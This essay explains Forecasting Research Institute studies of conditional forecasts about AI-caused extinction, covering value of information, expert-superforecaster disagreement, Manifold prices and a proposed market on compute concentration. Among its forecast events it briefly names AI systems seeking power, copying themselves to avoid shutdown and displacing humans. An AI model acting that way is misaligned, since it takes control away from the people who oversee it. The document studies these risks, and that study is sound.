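The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people for conditional forecasts about human extinction caused by AI, mainly to find out which nearer events would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee then proposed an event that was at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They also estimated what the probability would be if the event happened. The pair repeated this for later dates, building a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

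Interviewees could win $1,000 for suggesting one of the best questions. Their suggestions were often too vague to settle, so a separate team turned them into 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules.

To compare the questions, the researchers used the "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her score on the final question. The running example's invented numbers show how it works. A forecaster who doesn't know whether C will happen reports 8.56% for K, the catastrophe. Under a logarithmic rule, her expected score is

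0.0856 × ln 0.0856 + 0.9144 × ln 0.9144 = −0.2922.

If she learns that C has happened, she reports 11.8% and expects a score of −0.3629. If she learns that it hasn't, she reports 6.4% and expects −0.2378. C is 40% likely, so her average is

0.4 × (−0.3629) + 0.6 × (−0.2378) = −0.2879.

Knowing about C is therefore worth 0.0044 points. That is 1.5% of the 0.2922 points she would gain from knowing for certain whether K would happen, which would raise her score to zero.

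The same calculation for F, fast growth in AI capabilities, gives 10.9%, because K is 17.2% likely after fast growth and 2.8% likely otherwise. The speed of growth is therefore a more useful warning sign of K than concentration is.

An event can have a high value of information without causing the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their trees to causal links or ask interviewees about causation. In the running example, C is informative mainly because it is a sign of fast growth. If a lottery with the same 40% chance decided C, its value of information would fall from 1.5% of the maximum to about 0.2%, and C would lower the probability of catastrophe instead of raising it.

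### What the conditional trees found

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions at about a minute each, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. In total, they rated 13 of the new questions in detail, along with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Some of these ratings came from only seven of the forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues found that the new questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 times). Among questions due to resolve later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

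The ninefold advantage depends heavily on a few answers. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, housing, jobs or the internet. Its average score was 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster's answer scored 25%. That forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the average score would be about 0.5%.

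The shortlisting also helped the new questions. The researchers chose most of them for scoring well in the quick first round, but chose the popular ones for having many users. As a check, they added two new questions at random from the lower half of their list. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the popular questions' range of 0% to 0.28%. So interviews may be a good way to get a long list of questions, but much of the improvement seems to come from picking the best ones afterwards.

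Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a random selection of the questions, so only four to six answered each question. Their average estimate for extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. In the table, the risk ratio is the forecaster's probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by their current probability of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters' risk ratio | Superforecasters' share of maximum value | Experts' risk ratio | Experts' share of maximum value |
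|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or housing (by 2030) | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| No capable AI system shows good signs of sharing human aims (by 2070) | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
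| AI arms race with no dominant actor (by 2030) | 1.0 | 0.26% | 1.1 | 0.37% |

The question in the last row is the most closely related to concentration. It is based on a warning sign suggested by an expert, an arms race in which "no one actor comes out as clearly dominant". The question could resolve yes in two ways. In the first, the US and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI, their researchers collaborate much less, and the smaller of the two economies is at least 70% the size of the larger. In the second, private investment in AI reaches 0.5% of world output, and the second most valuable technology company is worth at least 70% as much as the first.

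Ratios of 1.0 and 1.1 don't show that concentration has little effect on the risk, because the question combines an arms race with the lack of a dominant actor, and these could push the risk in opposite directions. The answer could also be no because investment was low, even if no actor was dominant. A technology company can also be worth far more than its rivals because of phones or advertising rather than AI.

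The superforecasters also seem to have disagreed about whether such a race would raise or lower the risk. Their average ratio was 1.0, but the value of information was 0.26%, and it would have been zero if they had all thought the race irrelevant. The experts' suggestions were similarly mixed. One worried about many small labs independently building very intelligent systems. Another worried about an AI-run company becoming the most profitable on the New York Stock Exchange, with the next one far behind. The team hadn't finished turning either idea into a question when the report came out.

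The researchers did collect one full set of joint beliefs. For four of the superforecasters' most informative questions, they asked for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of answers and the risk of extinction in each. Seven people replied. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four bad events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. Companion markets would need this kind of survey, but even with four events it was demanding enough that the researchers didn't ask the experts to do it.

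Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey the previous summer, which may reflect new events or the effort of thinking through scenarios. Many forecasters also initially gave extinction a lower probability than the combination of extinction and some other event, which is logically impossible. The survey software detected these errors and prompted forecasters to correct them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, or at forecasts several decades ahead.

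### Why the two camps disagree

In an earlier project, the Institute tried to find out why worried experts and sceptical superforecasters disagreed so much about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion in spring 2023 between 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

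The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the discussion wasn't the reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups looked for "cruxes", events by about 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. They could expect learning the answer to narrow that gap by only 5%, to about 21.5 points.

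At least half of each group had some crux that was 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle would be. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks that some reassuring event is 20% likely. If it happens, her forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. The same event may not matter to the other camp. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

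Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or lead to very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

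The two groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. An event in 2030 is unlikely to settle this disagreement.

This makes a pooled price for K hard to interpret. If both camps traded with equal wealth and the price was the average belief, it would be near 10%, far from either group's median. The pooled gap between branches would come almost entirely from the concerned camp. Suppose a sceptic gave K a probability of 0.12% and C the invented 40%. Even if she thought K could happen only under a dominant developer, she would put K given C at just 0.3%, so her view about concentration would barely affect the average, however well reasoned it was.

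The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how strongly participants in the project thought the cruxes were correlated. For example, an AI system that seeks power is probably more likely if AI can also write and run new AI systems. Without knowing this, the institute says it can't tell how participants would respond if several cruxes came true, which matters for companion markets.

### Conditional forecasts in 2026

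The Institute has put some of its conditional questions on Manifold. In May 2026, Manifold's *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* had these prices for near-extinction before 2100:

| Event | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down an AI system for seeking power, before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or housing, before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
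| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

Only two people had traded, which may be why nobody noticed that the prices were barely consistent. The overall probability has to lie between the two prices in each row. It must be at least 13% to fit the first row and at most 13% to fit the last, so it can only be 13%, apart from rounding. That would mean traders were certain that revenue would keep doubling and that nobody would shut down a power-seeking system before 2050.

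AI forecasters could supply more participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates from benchmark results to July 2026 and estimates that the best AI forecasting systems score about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals. Part of their performance comes from software built around the models, which Metaculus found to help about as much as nine months of model progress. Such systems could forecast the dozens of combinations that bore human forecasters, and update them every week. But a good short-term record would be little evidence of accuracy on K, and a thousand copies of one model would add less information than a thousand independent traders because they would share its mistakes.

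None of these questions prices catastrophe both with and without a dominant AI developer.

### Turning a vague question into a pair

Manifold's question on concentrated power or wealth could be the starting point for a pair of conditional markets, though nearly all of it would have to change. Manifold took it from a list by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and one person will settle it after considering pay, the distribution of power and media coverage. Concentration of either power or wealth is enough for a yes, so a yes could mean a very rich elite in a free country or a police state in which everyone is richer. The change must also be "discontinuous" and caused by AI, but the question gives no threshold or test for either.

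The question has a further problem only when it is used as a condition. The criteria count a "very different and very bad" world as a yes. If AI had already done terrible harm, whoever settles the question would be more likely to say yes, and further catastrophe might also be more likely. The condition would then partly reflect how dangerous AI had turned out to be.

A usable version would first settle the condition:

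> On December 31, 2031, will one developer control more than 50% of the computing power of all AI chips in operation worldwide?

Forecasters would then answer a second question twice, assuming first a yes and then a no:

> Will a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI begin between January 1, 2032 and December 31, 2040, and within five years kill at least 10% of the people alive when it began?

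The data for the first question could come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's AI computing capacity. The sponsor would use Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2031 if Epoch AI published one by June 30, 2032. Otherwise, a panel of three people the sponsor had named before the question opened would estimate the figure from chip sales and company accounts.

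Two rules would cover most disputes about control. A chip would count towards the share of whoever had the exclusive right to use it under a contract of at least a year, and otherwise towards its owner's share. Companies would count as one developer if the same owner or government could appoint most of their directors, so a government that nationalised three companies would have their combined share.

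If the panel couldn't agree by the end of September 2032, the answer would be no. Manifold's nationalisation market has a similar rule: a case that is still unclear after 30 days resolves no. Defaulting to no ensures that exactly one of the two conditional forecasts counts. However, a secretive developer with 60% of the world's chips might then end up in the branch without C, which would make the two branches less distinct.

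For the second question, United Nations population figures could establish the number of deaths. A panel would decide whether AI was responsible, using a test that McCaslin and colleagues borrowed from the Institute's earlier tournament. Under this test, the event must have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. An attack by terrorists who could not have made their pathogen without a stolen model would therefore count. If the panel couldn't decide within two years after the five-year count ended, the answer would be no. If a catastrophe of this size began before 2032, the sponsor would cancel everything, since the catastrophe could have affected who controlled the chips.

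The same people should also forecast the first question. Each person's three numbers would then determine the probability she gives to each combination of outcomes, and the sponsor could publish the forecasts of the worried and relaxed camps separately. A companion question on fast growth would help correct for selection.

Carlini's question would also count a bloodless takeover by a few people with AI surveillance, which the rewritten catastrophe question, like K, leaves out.
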